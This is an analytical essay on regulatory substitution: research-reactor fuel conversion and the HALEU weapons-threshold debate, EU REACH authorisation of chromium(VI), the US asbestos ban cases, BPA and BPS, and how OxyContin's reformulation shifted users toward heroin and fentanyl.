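The programme reached its 111th conversion or confirmed shutdown with two cores at Kyoto University, according to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025). The total includes isotope facilities and reactors that closed without using the new fuel. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Facts on research and implication of the conversion*, over 70 reactors have converted. If both counts are right, roughly a third of the NNSA total may have closed instead of switching. Those closures removed HEU from use, but the scientists who worked there lost a neutron source.

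A single conversion can take a lot of work, as it did in Kyoto. One of the facility's three cores moved to a standard uranium silicide fuel in 2024, but the other two needed a new uranium-molybdenum fuel. Korean researchers turned the alloy into powder, and the French company Framatome pressed it and made a special aluminium casing for it. The collaboration took about ten years.

Converting or closing a reactor also leaves the old fuel behind. Venezuela's only research reactor shut down in the early 1990s, but the last of its HEU stayed there until 2026, when an American team shipped out about 13.5 kilograms of uranium (*NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor*, Nuclear News, 2026).

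### FRM II and the other reactors still waiting

Most of the reactors that still use highly enriched uranium (HEU) are the ones that need the most concentrated neutrons. Munich's FRM II, which started up in 2004, runs on uranium enriched to 93 per cent. It already uses uranium silicide, the dense compound that allowed other reactors to convert, but its designers combined it with HEU to get an intense neutron source from a compact core, so its replacement fuel has to be even denser.

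The reactor's 2003 licence required conversion by the end of 2010 if a suitable fuel was available. The Schumer Amendment had a similar condition but no date. The university was counting on a fuel made of uranium-molybdenum grains in aluminium. In late 2004 some test plates of that fuel swelled and burst, and improved versions still fell short in tests around 2013. No suitable fuel was available by the deadline, so the obligation did not take effect.

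The university then concentrated on monolithic uranium-molybdenum. Its engineers allow one to two years to design a test, one to make the plates, one to irradiate them and let them cool, and one or two to examine them. A round takes four to six years, and each builds on the one before, so three rounds would take 12 to 18 years. Calculations in 2022 showed that FRM II could run on this fuel enriched to below 20 per cent while losing at most 10 per cent of its neutrons, averaged over its instruments. In December 2025 the Technical University of Munich (2025) announced that two plates had survived irradiation in Belgium.

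In November 2026 Framatome made the first two full-size plates, using depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. A test assembly with real fuel is due to be irradiated in 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026). The fuel could also be used in France's Jules Horowitz reactor, which should start up in the 2030s. World Nuclear News' *EU project seeks to develop new research reactor fuel* lists that reactor as part of the same European project.

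Opponents of the reactor sued over its continued use of HEU and lost at the final stage in August 2025, according to MLZ, the research centre that operates at the reactor. FRM II can keep using HEU until it converts. Critics can reasonably object that such a condition lets an operator continue for decades, but judging by the record of burst plates, engineering problems caused most of the delay.

The Munich university lists eight high-performance reactors outside Russia that still use HEU. Five are American, one is Belgian, one is French and the eighth is FRM II. Physics Today reported that the last of the American reactors would convert in 2032, and Brown and Glaser cite a plan to end all civilian use of HEU by 2035. No reactor of this type has converted yet, and the replacement fuel was still unqualified in 2026, so another failed test would probably make those dates impossible to meet.

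The programme never covered warships. American submarines and aircraft carriers run on HEU. The government announced in 2016 that it would study LEU for them, but according to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), the NNSA is still keeping a reserve of both HEU and LEU for national security needs until the 2040s. Foreign universities can fairly point out that the United States, which is asking them to convert, has more high-performance reactors left to convert than any country except Russia, even without counting its navy.

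### Is just under 20 per cent low enough?

High-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, is uranium in the upper part of the low-enriched range, from 5 or 10 per cent (definitions vary) to just under 20. For decades research reactors were nearly its only users, but many designers of new power reactors now want it too. In 2018 the American nuclear industry's lobby group asked the US government to make more than a hundred tonnes a year available by the late 2020s. The government has since promised some to NASA for a nuclear-powered Mars mission and some to the company Radiant for an Air Force microreactor (World Nuclear News, *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations*, 2026).

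Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), including Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, argued in *Science* that these plans rest on a misunderstanding of the 20 per cent line. They point out that the 1954 analysis never treated uranium between 10 and 20 per cent as harmless in large amounts, and that American regulators later exempted any quantity below 20 per cent from their strictest security rules. The exemption did little harm while only research reactors used HALEU, because each held too little for a practical weapon, but many of the new power reactors would contain hundreds or thousands of kilograms.

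"The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium" (2024) used a published formula for explosive yield to estimate that uranium enriched above about 12 per cent could make a practical weapon, and that several hundred kilograms to a tonne at 19.75 per cent could match the Hiroshima bomb. It called for a new study by the weapons laboratories, with independent review, and suggested limiting power reactor fuel to 10 or 12 per cent. If companies kept using higher enrichments, it recommended that large quantities be protected like weapons material, with guards able to prevent a theft and not just detect one.

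Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, reply that the formula is unreliable here. Scientists derived it for material in which the chain reaction grows extremely fast, but in HALEU the reaction grows much more slowly, so a device could come apart before releasing much energy. They applied the formula to ten tonnes of 6 per cent uranium and got an explosion of about 50 kilotons, which shows that the formula alone does not distinguish practical weapons from impractical ones. The example only partly undermines the argument of Kemp and colleagues, who accept that uranium above about 6 per cent can sustain a fast chain reaction but rule out a weapon at around that enrichment as too large.

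Both papers cite J. Carson Mark, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos for decades. Kemp and colleagues report that Mark told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10 per cent was usable in weapons. Cosgrove and Read quote more of his testimony, in which he said it was "possible on paper to imagine" such a weapon, but that the penalties were "quite tremendous". The longer quotation supports Cosgrove and Read's point that the weapon would be hard to make, but it hardly supports treating uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent as safe in any amount.

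Cosgrove and Read make a stronger argument about the drawbacks of a lower limit. Kemp and colleagues gave these one sentence, predicting "only modest economic consequences", and cited a workshop on very small reactors. A limit of 12 per cent would make some small high-temperature reactors unviable. Fast reactors, which need more concentrated fuel to sustain a chain reaction, could run only on plutonium. Replacing HALEU with plutonium, which Kemp and colleagues call a much more attractive bomb material, would be a regrettable substitution.

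The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, objected that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of diversion, and that any change should come through the IAEA and not from the United States alone. Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel replied that countries are responsible for their own nuclear security and that the existing standards date from a time of small quantities (quoted in Maize, *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*). The 60-year record is good, but it comes from sites with a few kilograms each and is little evidence about sites with several tonnes.

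Stricter protection for large quantities would avoid most of the cost that Cosgrove and Read describe, because designers could keep their fuel and pay for better security. It would also restore something like Hafstad's second condition, a limit based on quantity as well as enrichment. Lyman (2025) has since worked out the amount of HALEU at which the strictest rules should start, in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*. International inspection would be harder to change because, as Moore notes, the IAEA would have to inspect more often if it lowered the quantities it looks for, and it is already short of money.

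All sides support an official assessment. In January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, wrote in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* that the agency was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies. She added that such assessments are largely classified. Reactor companies and foreign governments would therefore have to accept the limit, new or old, without seeing most of the evidence for it.

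## Chemical laws that demand safer alternatives

The rules on refrigerants, petrol and reactor fuel each dealt with a single hazard, but the European Union's chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), imposes a general duty to substitute. Since it took effect in 2007, a company that wants to keep using certain dangerous substances must usually prove that it has no suitable alternative. American law put the burden of proof on the government, and in 1991 a court ruled that an agency banning a product also had to weigh the dangers of its replacements.

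### Asking permission under REACH

An EU country or the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) first proposes a chemical as a "substance of very high concern". Most of these cause cancer, damage fertility, or persist and build up in living things. If the proposal succeeds, ECHA puts the chemical on a public candidate list. The European Commission, the EU's executive, later moves some candidates to the Authorisation List and sets a sunset date for each, after which nobody may sell or use the substance without permission. It also sets a latest application date, at least 18 months earlier. A company that applies by then may continue past the sunset date until the Commission decides. According to Guichet.lu's *Authorisation for the use of substances of concern*, a Luxembourg government guide, an application can take 12 to 24 months to prepare.

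An applicant files three reports, listed in ECHA's *Checklist for preparing an application for authorisation or a review report* (2017). The chemical safety report estimates how much of the substance workers and the public take in. The socio-economic analysis compares the health damage with what society would lose if the use stopped. The analysis of alternatives assesses whether other substances and processes would work, what they would cost, whether they would be safer and when they would be ready. If a suitable alternative exists, the applicant must present a plan for switching to it, as the Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, explains.

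The Commission can grant permission if the applicant keeps exposure below a level known to be safe. Many carcinogens have no such level. For those, the applicant has to show that the benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Two ECHA committees, one on risk and one on economics, give opinions before the Commission decides.

Permission comes with a review date, usually four, seven or twelve years away. To keep the permission, the holder must file a review report with an updated analysis of alternatives at least 18 months before that date, according to the British version of the rules, *Granting of authorisations* (2021). It works like an essential-use exemption that the user must requalify for every few years.

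### Hexavalent chromium

Several industrial compounds, including chromium trioxide, contain hexavalent chromium, or chromium(VI). To plate a part with hard chrome, workers lower it into a bath of chromium trioxide and pass a current through the bath. The coating is ordinary chromium metal, but the bath gives off a mist that causes lung cancer. Aircraft makers also rely on chromium(VI) in primers that stop corrosion. Chromium trioxide moved slowly through the regulatory system.

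| Step | Date for chromium trioxide |
|---|---|
| ECHA adds it to the candidate list | December 2010 |
| The Commission adds it to the Authorisation List | April 2013 |
| Latest application date | 21 March 2016 |
| Sunset date | 21 September 2017 |
| The Commission authorises a large group application | 18 December 2020 |
| The EU Court of Justice annuls most of that authorisation | 20 April 2023 |

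A consortium of suppliers filed the group application on behalf of their customers, many of them plating and surface-treatment firms. A single application saved a lot of paperwork, but it made the analysis of alternatives nearly impossible to check. Chromium plating is used on hydraulic rods, engine parts, printing rollers and many other products, and an alternative that suits one may be useless for another.

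In 2019 Sweden won a case against the Commission in the EU courts over lead chromate pigments, which manufacturers used in paint for uses such as road markings. The judges held that if doubts remain about whether alternatives exist, the applicant has not met its burden of proof and the Commission must refuse authorisation.

The European Parliament then challenged the chromium decision. The Commission had accepted gaps in the consortium's evidence and tried to make up for them by limiting the authorisation to jobs that needed particular properties, such as hardness or corrosion resistance. Each plating firm therefore had to judge whether its own work qualified. In *European Parliament v Commission* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the Commission had not shown that the conditions were met, and annulled the authorisation for most of the uses. The Court kept the annulled authorisation in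 force for up to a year so that the Commission could decide again.

After the judgment, firms that had relied on the consortium needed narrower applications with evidence about their own products. According to Sagentia's *ECHA publishes its proposals for the restriction of chromium (VI) substances* (2025), the large number of these applications delayed decisions and left companies unsure of the rules. The backlog remained in March 2026, when all 11 draft opinions the committees sent to applicants concerned chromium(VI), as reported in CDX's *ECHA Committees Advance Chromium VI and Octocrylene Dossiers* (2026).

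In 2023 the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction instead. A restriction applies to everyone at once, and the authorities have to justify it. ECHA published its proposal in the spring of 2025. It would ban chromium(VI) compounds except in listed types of use, such as electroplating and primers, where firms would have to keep worker exposure and emissions below set limits. In June 2026 the economics committee agreed a draft opinion on a version covering thirteen compounds, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026). Both committees now support an EU-wide restriction, according to Szombathy's *ECHA publishes opinion on chromium(VI) restriction proposal* (2026).

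The change would give up part of the original aim, because a plating firm in a listed category would no longer have to show that it had looked for a replacement, only that its workers' exposure to the mist was low enough. Governments regulated match factories similarly, with ventilation and dental inspections, before they banned white phosphorus. Exposure limits may still protect more workers than a system that cannot keep up with its applications, because a firm can keep operating as before while it waits for a decision.

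### Did companies switch because of authorisation?

The evidence on whether authorisation works is mixed. Umweltbundesamt (2021), a study for Germany's environment agency, reviewed the literature and example cases and concluded that authorisation generally achieves its aims. It also found that regulators could choose substances better, learn more about how companies use them, and decide faster. Example cases can show that a firm switched after a listing, but not whether it would have switched anyway.

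Measuring the effect is hard because firms that gave up a listed chemical never applied for authorisation. The applications cover only firms that wanted to keep using one, so they make the system look weaker than it is. The Chemical Industries Association says that for many companies authorisation means moving to safer technology. This is plausible because an application requires a fee and one or two years of work, and a firm with a cheap alternative would rather switch. For such firms the procedure works much like the American tax on white phosphorus matches.

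The system works less well on firms with something to lose by switching, because they write the analysis of alternatives themselves. ChemSec, a campaign group, objects that the economics committee assumes a public consultation will reveal any alternative the applicant left out. The maker of a rival product may not know the consultation is happening. ChemSec wants the Commission to review or withdraw a permission if an alternative turns up later, especially if the applicant knew about it. The strongest evidence against the system is that many firms still use chromium(VI) nine years after the sunset date for chromium trioxide.

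### The American asbestos ban of 1989

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that resists heat and most chemicals. Breathing its dust causes lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen) and asbestosis (scarring of the lungs). In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA ordered an end to nearly all asbestos products in three stages, timed partly by when it expected adequate substitutes to be available. It estimated that the rule would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if future deaths were discounted.

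The EPA acted under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which required it to use the "least burdensome" measure that would adequately protect people. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

The judges' main objection was that the EPA had compared only the existing rules and a complete ban. It had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. The judges wanted the agency to start with the mildest measure, such as warning labels, and work upwards, calculating the costs and benefits of each. They also thought some of the bans absurdly expensive. Banning asbestos cement pipe would save about three lives over 13 years for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million a life. The EPA replied that more lives would be saved later. The judges answered that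 those benefits were uncounted because the agency itself had stopped its calculation after 13 years.

The court also objected to the EPA's ban on some uses that had no adequate substitute yet. The EPA had argued that the ban would prompt companies to invent substitutes, and that it could grant waivers if they did not. The judges agreed that bans can lead to innovation. But a waiver put the burden on the user, and the EPA meant to grant waivers only rarely, so the court held that the agency needed a stronger case for banning a product that had no replacement.

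The EPA had also refused to assess the dangers of the substitutes, even those known to cause cancer. It argued that it should not delay action on asbestos, whose deadly effects were well understood, until it had measured the risk of every replacement. The court answered that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its substitute caused it.

Brakes were the best example of the court's point. They accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that the EPA expected to prevent. Most new vehicles already had asbestos-free disc brakes, and the judges indicated that they might have upheld a ban on asbestos brakes in new vehicles if the agency had considered milder measures. But older cars had brakes designed around asbestos. Engineers the EPA had commissioned warned that replacement parts made of other materials might not be safe, and the agency had not estimated how many people might die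 in crashes as a result.

### Should regulators have to weigh the substitute?

The argument for the court's demand is that a regulator who ignores the dangers of substitutes can make people less safe. CFCs replaced dangerous refrigerants but destroyed ozone, and the hydrofluorocarbons that followed warmed the climate. The demand was also narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. The EPA had to consider the dangers of a likely substitute only once somebody produced credible evidence of them, and it did not have to find and test every possible substitute.

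In practice that condition is easy to meet. By the time a regulator proposes a ban, scientists have usually studied the old product for decades (the EPA's panel had reviewed more than a hundred studies of asbestos), while the newer materials have a short record and many open questions. The makers of the old product have a strong incentive to raise those questions, and the agency has to answer them. A rule that treats uncertainty about the replacement as a reason to wait therefore favours the product already on sale.

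The court itself made this kind of mistake with asbestos pipe. The most likely replacement was PVC, which is made from vinyl chloride, a carcinogen. The judges cited an estimate that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year, far more than the ban on asbestos pipe would prevent. But that estimate covered all PVC plants, and the relevant number was the deaths from making only the additional PVC needed to replace asbestos pipe. The judges also noted that strict controls might cut the 20 deaths to one, which supports regulating PVC plants more than it supports keeping asbestos pipe.

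A sensible version of the duty would compare the harm a substitute adds with the harm it avoids, and accept rough estimates of both. The court was right to object that the EPA made no such comparison for brakes, where it mattered most.

The ruling affected much more than asbestos. Rothschild (2024) writes in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* that after 1991 the EPA never again tried to use its power under the act to prohibit a chemical, and that people long regarded the law as a dead letter. Rothschild does not separate the effect of the duty to weigh substitutes from that of the "least burdensome" test, but Congress seems to have blamed the test. In 2016 it removed the test, which the Congressional Record calls "paralyzing", and kept a milder duty to consider alternatives. Before a ban, the EPA must now consider, as far as practicable, whether feasible alternatives that benefit health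 or the environment will be reasonably available when the ban takes effect.

### Where American asbestos rules stand

Asbestos use had mostly ended by the time the EPA tried again. Consumption of the raw mineral was below 0.1 per cent of its early-1970s peak, according to the EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024). By 2000 virtually no new cars sold in the United States had asbestos brakes. The substitute replacement brakes that had worried the court in 1991 had taken nearly the whole market, at an extra cost of about $5 a brake. Companies had switched partly because the health effects were so well known, and partly because of lawsuits, after a 1973 ruling by the same Fifth Circuit opened the way to large-scale asbestos litigation.

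The 2024 rule bans the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The main users were eight plants that make chlorine and caustic soda and use asbestos diaphragms to separate the chemicals. Converting them will cost $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion. The EPA first proposed to give them two years, but local officials worried about the supply of chlorine for drinking water. The final rule banned imports at once and generally gives plants five years to convert. A company converting several plants to a newer membrane process may keep asbestos diaphragms at up to two of them until May 2032.

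The rule would almost certainly have failed the 1991 test. Only about 80 workers handle the diaphragms, so the cancer cases the EPA could put a value on come to between $3,000 and $6,000 a year. The net cost to the industry could reach $43 million a year, though the industry would save $1 million a year if the discount rate is lower and the higher-grade caustic soda that membranes produce keeps selling at a premium. Under the 2016 amendments, the EPA decides without considering cost whether a risk is unreasonable, and if it is, must remove it.

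This time the agency examined the substitutes. The replacement diaphragms contain a higher concentration of PFAS, the "forever chemicals", and the membranes are made of them. Both last several times longer than asbestos diaphragms, so the EPA could not tell whether total PFAS use would rise or fall. It judged the benefit of removing a known carcinogen large enough to go ahead.

Chemical companies challenged the asbestos ban as too strict, while a trade union and health groups challenged it as too weak. The EPA began to reconsider it in 2025 but gave up that July (Gelman, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, 2026). On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* because none of the groups had proved that the rule harmed its members. The ban therefore stands, but the judges did not consider whether it was lawful. It does not cover other types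 of asbestos or the large amount already in buildings.

Other bans under the act look less secure. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down the EPA's 2024 rule prohibiting 40 of the 53 uses of the solvent methylene chloride (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*).

### Bisphenol A and bisphenol S

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make polycarbonate, a hard clear plastic, and the resins that line food cans. They also use it as the developer in heat-sensitive receipt paper. Chemists have known since the 1930s that it weakly imitates oestrogen, a sex hormone. After parents became alarmed, the EU banned it from babies' bottles in 2011 and from receipts, above a trace level, in 2020.

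Many makers of receipt paper changed to bisphenol S (BPS), and some makers of babies' bottles chose polyethersulfone, a plastic made from BPS. BPA and BPS molecules both have two rings called phenols, joined by a short bridge, and differ only in the bridge. This similarity made BPS a practical substitute. In receipt paper, the phenols darken a colourless dye when the printer heats the paper, so makers could use BPS in much the same coating on the same machines. BPS can also form plastics because both ends of the molecule can link up into chains. The rules named only BPA, so a product containing BPS could carry a "BPA-free" label. Toxicologists had also studied BPS much less, and many buyers assumed it was safe because they had heard nothing bad about it.

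But the phenol ring also lets these molecules fit the body's oestrogen receptor. It was largely responsible for both BPA's usefulness and its hazard, and replacements chosen to fit the same process kept it.

| | BPA | BPS |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge between the two phenols | carbon with two methyl groups | sulfur with two oxygen atoms |
| Average oestrogen-like potency in laboratory tests (BPA = 1) | 1 | 0.32 |
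| Share of a swallowed dose reaching a pig's bloodstream unchanged | 0.5 per cent | 57 per cent |

The potency figure comes from *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015), a review of 32 studies that found the replacements acted on hormones in similar ways to BPA and with potency of the same order of magnitude. The pig figures come from *Oral Systemic Bioavailability of Bisphenol A and Bisphenol S in Pigs* (Gayrard and colleagues, 2019). The gut and liver quickly disable most swallowed BPA, but much less of the BPS. Multiplying the relative potency of BPS by the ratio of the shares that reach the blood suggests that a swallowed dose of BPS would have roughly 0.32 × (57 ÷ 0.5), or about 36 times, the oestrogen-like activity in the blood that the same dose of BPA would have. This is a reason for concern rather than an estimate of harm, because the calculation mixes cell tests with animal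 data and doesn't account for how much BPS people swallow.

Scientists still disagree about how dangerous BPA is at everyday doses. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a factor of 20,000, while Germany's risk assessment institute argued for a much higher limit. If the German institute is right, replacing BPA with BPS did little good or harm, but if the food authority is right, it was a serious mistake.

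### Regulating by group

In December 2024, the EU changed its approach and banned BPA in materials that touch food, with a general deadline of July 2026, a later one for some cans, and a few exemptions. The rule also extends to other bisphenols and their derivatives, without a new law, once the EU formally classifies them as causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or as disrupting human hormones. The EU had already classified BPS as toxic to reproduction, so can makers could not simply switch to it.

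The rule still depends on classification, which takes years of testing and argument. A manufacturer could legally switch to a bisphenol that toxicologists have barely studied and use it until there is enough evidence to classify it. Closing that gap would mean banning the whole family by its structure, as five European countries have proposed for PFAS. Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026), a law firm advisory, reports that ECHA's risk committee supported EU-wide restrictions in its final opinion in March 2026. ECHA's economics committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. ECHA borrowed the idea on a small scale for chromium. The National Law Review reports that the agency added barium chromate to the proposed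 restriction so that firms could not switch to it.

A group rule spares regulators from restricting near-copies one at a time, and it puts the burden of uncertainty on the manufacturer. But members of a chemical family can differ widely in how dangerous they are and how hard they are to replace. American chlorine plants are replacing asbestos with membranes that are themselves PFAS, so a ban on the whole family without exemptions would ban the replacement too. Regulators who allow exemptions have to decide, use by use, whether an alternative exists, and they will again depend largely on what the users tell them.

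## Painkillers redesigned against abuse

A safer brake that worked as well could satisfy everyone who bought asbestos brakes, because none of them wanted the asbestos dust. The painkiller OxyContin was used both by patients who wanted steady pain relief and by people who wanted the rapid high they could get by breaking the tablet. In 2010 its maker introduced a tablet that worked as well for patients but was much less useful for getting high. Heroin deaths began to climb the next month.

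### The new tablet

OxyContin is a slow-release form of oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine. Purdue Pharma introduced it in 1996. Each tablet held a 12-hour supply, and crushing it released the whole dose at once. Purdue promoted the drug aggressively, and in 2007 it pleaded guilty to misleading people about the risk of addiction. Sales still exceeded $3 billion in 2010.

In April 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a new OxyContin tablet that is hard to crush, break or dissolve. The active ingredient and the price stayed the same. Purdue stopped shipping the old tablet on 5 August and began shipping the new one on 9 August, without public notice. No other company made the drug, so the old version's share of OxyContin prescriptions fell to 7.4 per cent in January 2011 and 0.6 per cent that December.

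No law had ordered the change, and other firms hoped to sell generic copies of the old tablet. On 16 April 2013, the day a patent on the old tablet was due to expire, the FDA refused to approve any generic copies of it (Karst's *"Opioid Spring" Blossoms* (2013)). The agency reasoned that the two versions relieved pain equally well but the old one was easier to abuse, so its benefits no longer outweighed its risks (FDA's *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013)). It withdrew approval of the old tablet that August (FDA's *Withdrawal of Approval of a New Drug Application for Oxycontin* (2013)).

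The decision kept generic copies from bringing the hazard back at a lower price. It also protected Purdue from cheap competition, much as limits on CFCs gave DuPont a market for its replacement chemicals.

### Misuse of OxyContin fell

In a national survey, the share of people who reported misusing OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Other policies against painkiller abuse probably contributed, but the rate fell most in the states with the most misuse beforehand, where the redesign should have mattered most. It dropped by nearly half in those states and rose slightly in the states with the least misuse.

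In 2013 the FDA said that studies of actual use "suggest, but do not confirm" a reduction in snorting and injecting. In September 2020 its advisers reviewed Purdue's follow-up studies and voted 20 to 7 that the redesigned OxyContin had meaningfully reduced both, according to Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. But The Hospitalist (2020) reports that most of them did not think it had reduced opioid abuse or overdoses overall. People could still swallow too many tablets, which is one of the most common forms of misuse. The FDA's reviewers thought it unclear whether the redesign had a net benefit for public health, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills.

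### Heroin deaths rose

Many people who gave up OxyContin still wanted an opioid, and heroin was cheap and widely available. In a small survey of people entering drug treatment, about a third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 per cent of those, or about 23 per cent of all respondents, had chosen heroin. Such surveys cannot show how many deaths the switch caused, because governments were changing other opioid policies at the same time and the redesign reached the whole country at once.

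Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, got around this by comparing states. Before the redesign, the share of people misusing OxyContin each year ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. If the redesign pushed people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in states like Rhode Island. The method assumes that, without the redesign, heroin deaths would have followed similar paths in states with high and low misuse. That is impossible to prove, but it is supported by the fact that before 2010 heroin deaths had almost no relation to OxyContin misuse, in level or trend. The two became linked in the year after the redesign.

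In states where OxyContin misuse had been one percentage point higher before the redesign, it fell by an additional 0.8 points afterwards, and there were 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives 3.1 deaths per 100,000 people for each point by which misuse fell. One point is 1,000 people out of 100,000, so the estimate amounts to roughly three extra heroin deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin.

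The main rival explanation is that something else happened in the same states at the same time. Florida, for example, closed many of its "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone, including visitors from other states. Alpert and colleagues reran the calculation in several ways to test this explanation.

| Version of the calculation | Extra heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013, for each point of earlier OxyContin misuse |
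|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.5 |
| Without Florida | 2.7 |
| Without Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia | 2.2 |
| Western states only (a small, noisy sample) | 2.7 |
| Allowing for misuse of painkillers in general | 3.6 |
| Misuse measured in 2004–2005 only | 2.7 |
| Misuse measured in 2008–2009 only | 1.3 |

The figure that accounts for other painkillers is the most informative. A general crackdown on opioids should have had the most effect where people misused painkillers of every kind, but only OxyContin misuse predicted the rise in heroin deaths. Alpert and colleagues attribute the lower figure in the last row partly to noise in a single survey wave and partly to the wider spread of misuse rates between states in those years. It is still a weakness, because it shows that the size of the effect depends on how they measured misuse.

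They estimate that the redesign caused as much as 80 per cent of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The death rate doubled in those years, and their model predicts a rise of only 21 per cent without the redesign. That prediction is based on a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse. No such state exists, so the 80 per cent estimate is less reliable than the comparison between states.

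### Dating the change

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2018), Evans, Lieber and Power used monthly heroin deaths from 2004 to 2014 to find when the trend changed. They tested every month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011 as a possible turning point, fitting one curve to the deaths before it and another to the deaths after it, then picked the month where the two curves differed most clearly. That month was September 2010, one month after the new tablet arrived. Oxycodone shipments stopped growing in the third quarter of that year, and none of the seven other opioids the government tracks showed a significant downward break then.

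Medical researchers have objected that heroin use was already rising before 2010, but that slow rise does not explain why the pace changed suddenly in one particular month. The timing is also evidence against the Florida explanation, since most of the state's crackdown took effect in the second half of 2011. The clearest break came in October 2011 in the states that had bought heavily from Florida's clinics, and in August 2010 in the others. By the end of 2014, heroin deaths had risen 4.5-fold in the first group and 3.5-fold in the second, so Evans and colleagues conclude that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in the states that relied on Florida.

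They also sorted states into four groups by how much oxycodone each had received and how many heroin deaths each already had, a rough measure of how easily people could buy heroin. After the redesign, combined deaths from opioids and heroin grew more slowly in three of the groups, but not in the states with a lot of both drugs. Displacement therefore depended on whether a dangerous alternative was easy to get. Open-weight models may be such an alternative when developers restrict other AI models.

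### Did the redesign save any lives?

Both studies found no net reduction in overdose deaths in the first few years, and both state the result strongly. Evans and colleagues write that a heroin death replaced each prevented opioid death, but their test shows only that the data do not rule out one-for-one replacement. Alpert and colleagues' estimates for total overdoses are also too noisy to rule out a modest decrease or increase.

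Even a minority of people switching to heroin could cancel the benefit. Evans and colleagues put the yearly risk of a fatal overdose at about 0.15 per cent for people who misuse painkillers and 0.5 per cent for people who use heroin. On these rough figures, deaths would rise if more than three in ten (0.15/0.5) of those who gave up painkillers moved to heroin, even if everyone else quit drugs. The real threshold was probably higher, because people who crushed OxyContin ran more risk than the average painkiller misuser.

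The redesign gave patients a true substitute, but for people who misused the drug it was closer to a prohibition, because it took away what they wanted without replacing it. Alpert and colleagues recommend treating addiction with medication instead of relying on supply limits alone. A 2023 study of a rival painkiller also recommends steering demand towards the least harmful opioids, such as methadone and buprenorphine, which doctors use to treat addiction.

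### Opana ER

*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) shows that many people did not go straight to heroin after OxyContin was redesigned. Opana ER, another high-dose, slow-release opioid, had no protection against crushing until 2012. Its use roughly doubled in the 18 months after OxyContin changed, and by January 2012 the increase equalled about 41 per cent of the fall in OxyContin use. After its maker, Endo, redesigned Opana ER too, its use dropped back to the earlier level, and states that had used a lot of it saw another wave of heroin deaths. Graham and colleagues estimate that growth in heroin deaths up to 2016 would have been as much as a third lower if people had been unable to switch to Opana ER from 2010. Earlier studies had attributed the second wave of heroin deaths to OxyContin alone.

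The new Opana ER was a regrettable substitution. People could still inject it, and researchers link it to a 2015 HIV outbreak in Indiana and to cases of a dangerous blood disorder. The FDA had refused to approve some of the abuse-deterrent claims Endo wanted on the label. In June 2013, two months after blocking copies of the old OxyContin, the FDA found that Endo had withdrawn the old Opana ER for reasons other than safety (FDA's *Determination That OPANA ER (Oxymorphone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013)). This allowed generic versions of the old tablet. Endo took the redesigned tablet off the market in 2017 at the FDA's urging.

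### Fentanyl and the longer run

*The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) repeated the comparison of states with data up to 2017 and found that the link between earlier OxyContin misuse and overdose deaths grew stronger each year. Supporters of the redesign could reasonably hope that it would help in the long run, because fewer new people would become addicted even if people already addicted might switch drugs. In that case, the number of people entering drug treatment for the first time should have fallen. Instead, it rose faster in the states more exposed to the redesign.

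Researchers blame the growth of the illegal market for the rise in overdose deaths. As more people bought heroin, dealers had a reason to stretch it with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times stronger. From 2013, fentanyl deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been highest. Deaths involving cocaine followed the same pattern, but only when a synthetic opioid was also present, which suggests that fentanyl had got into the cocaine supply or that people were taking the two together.

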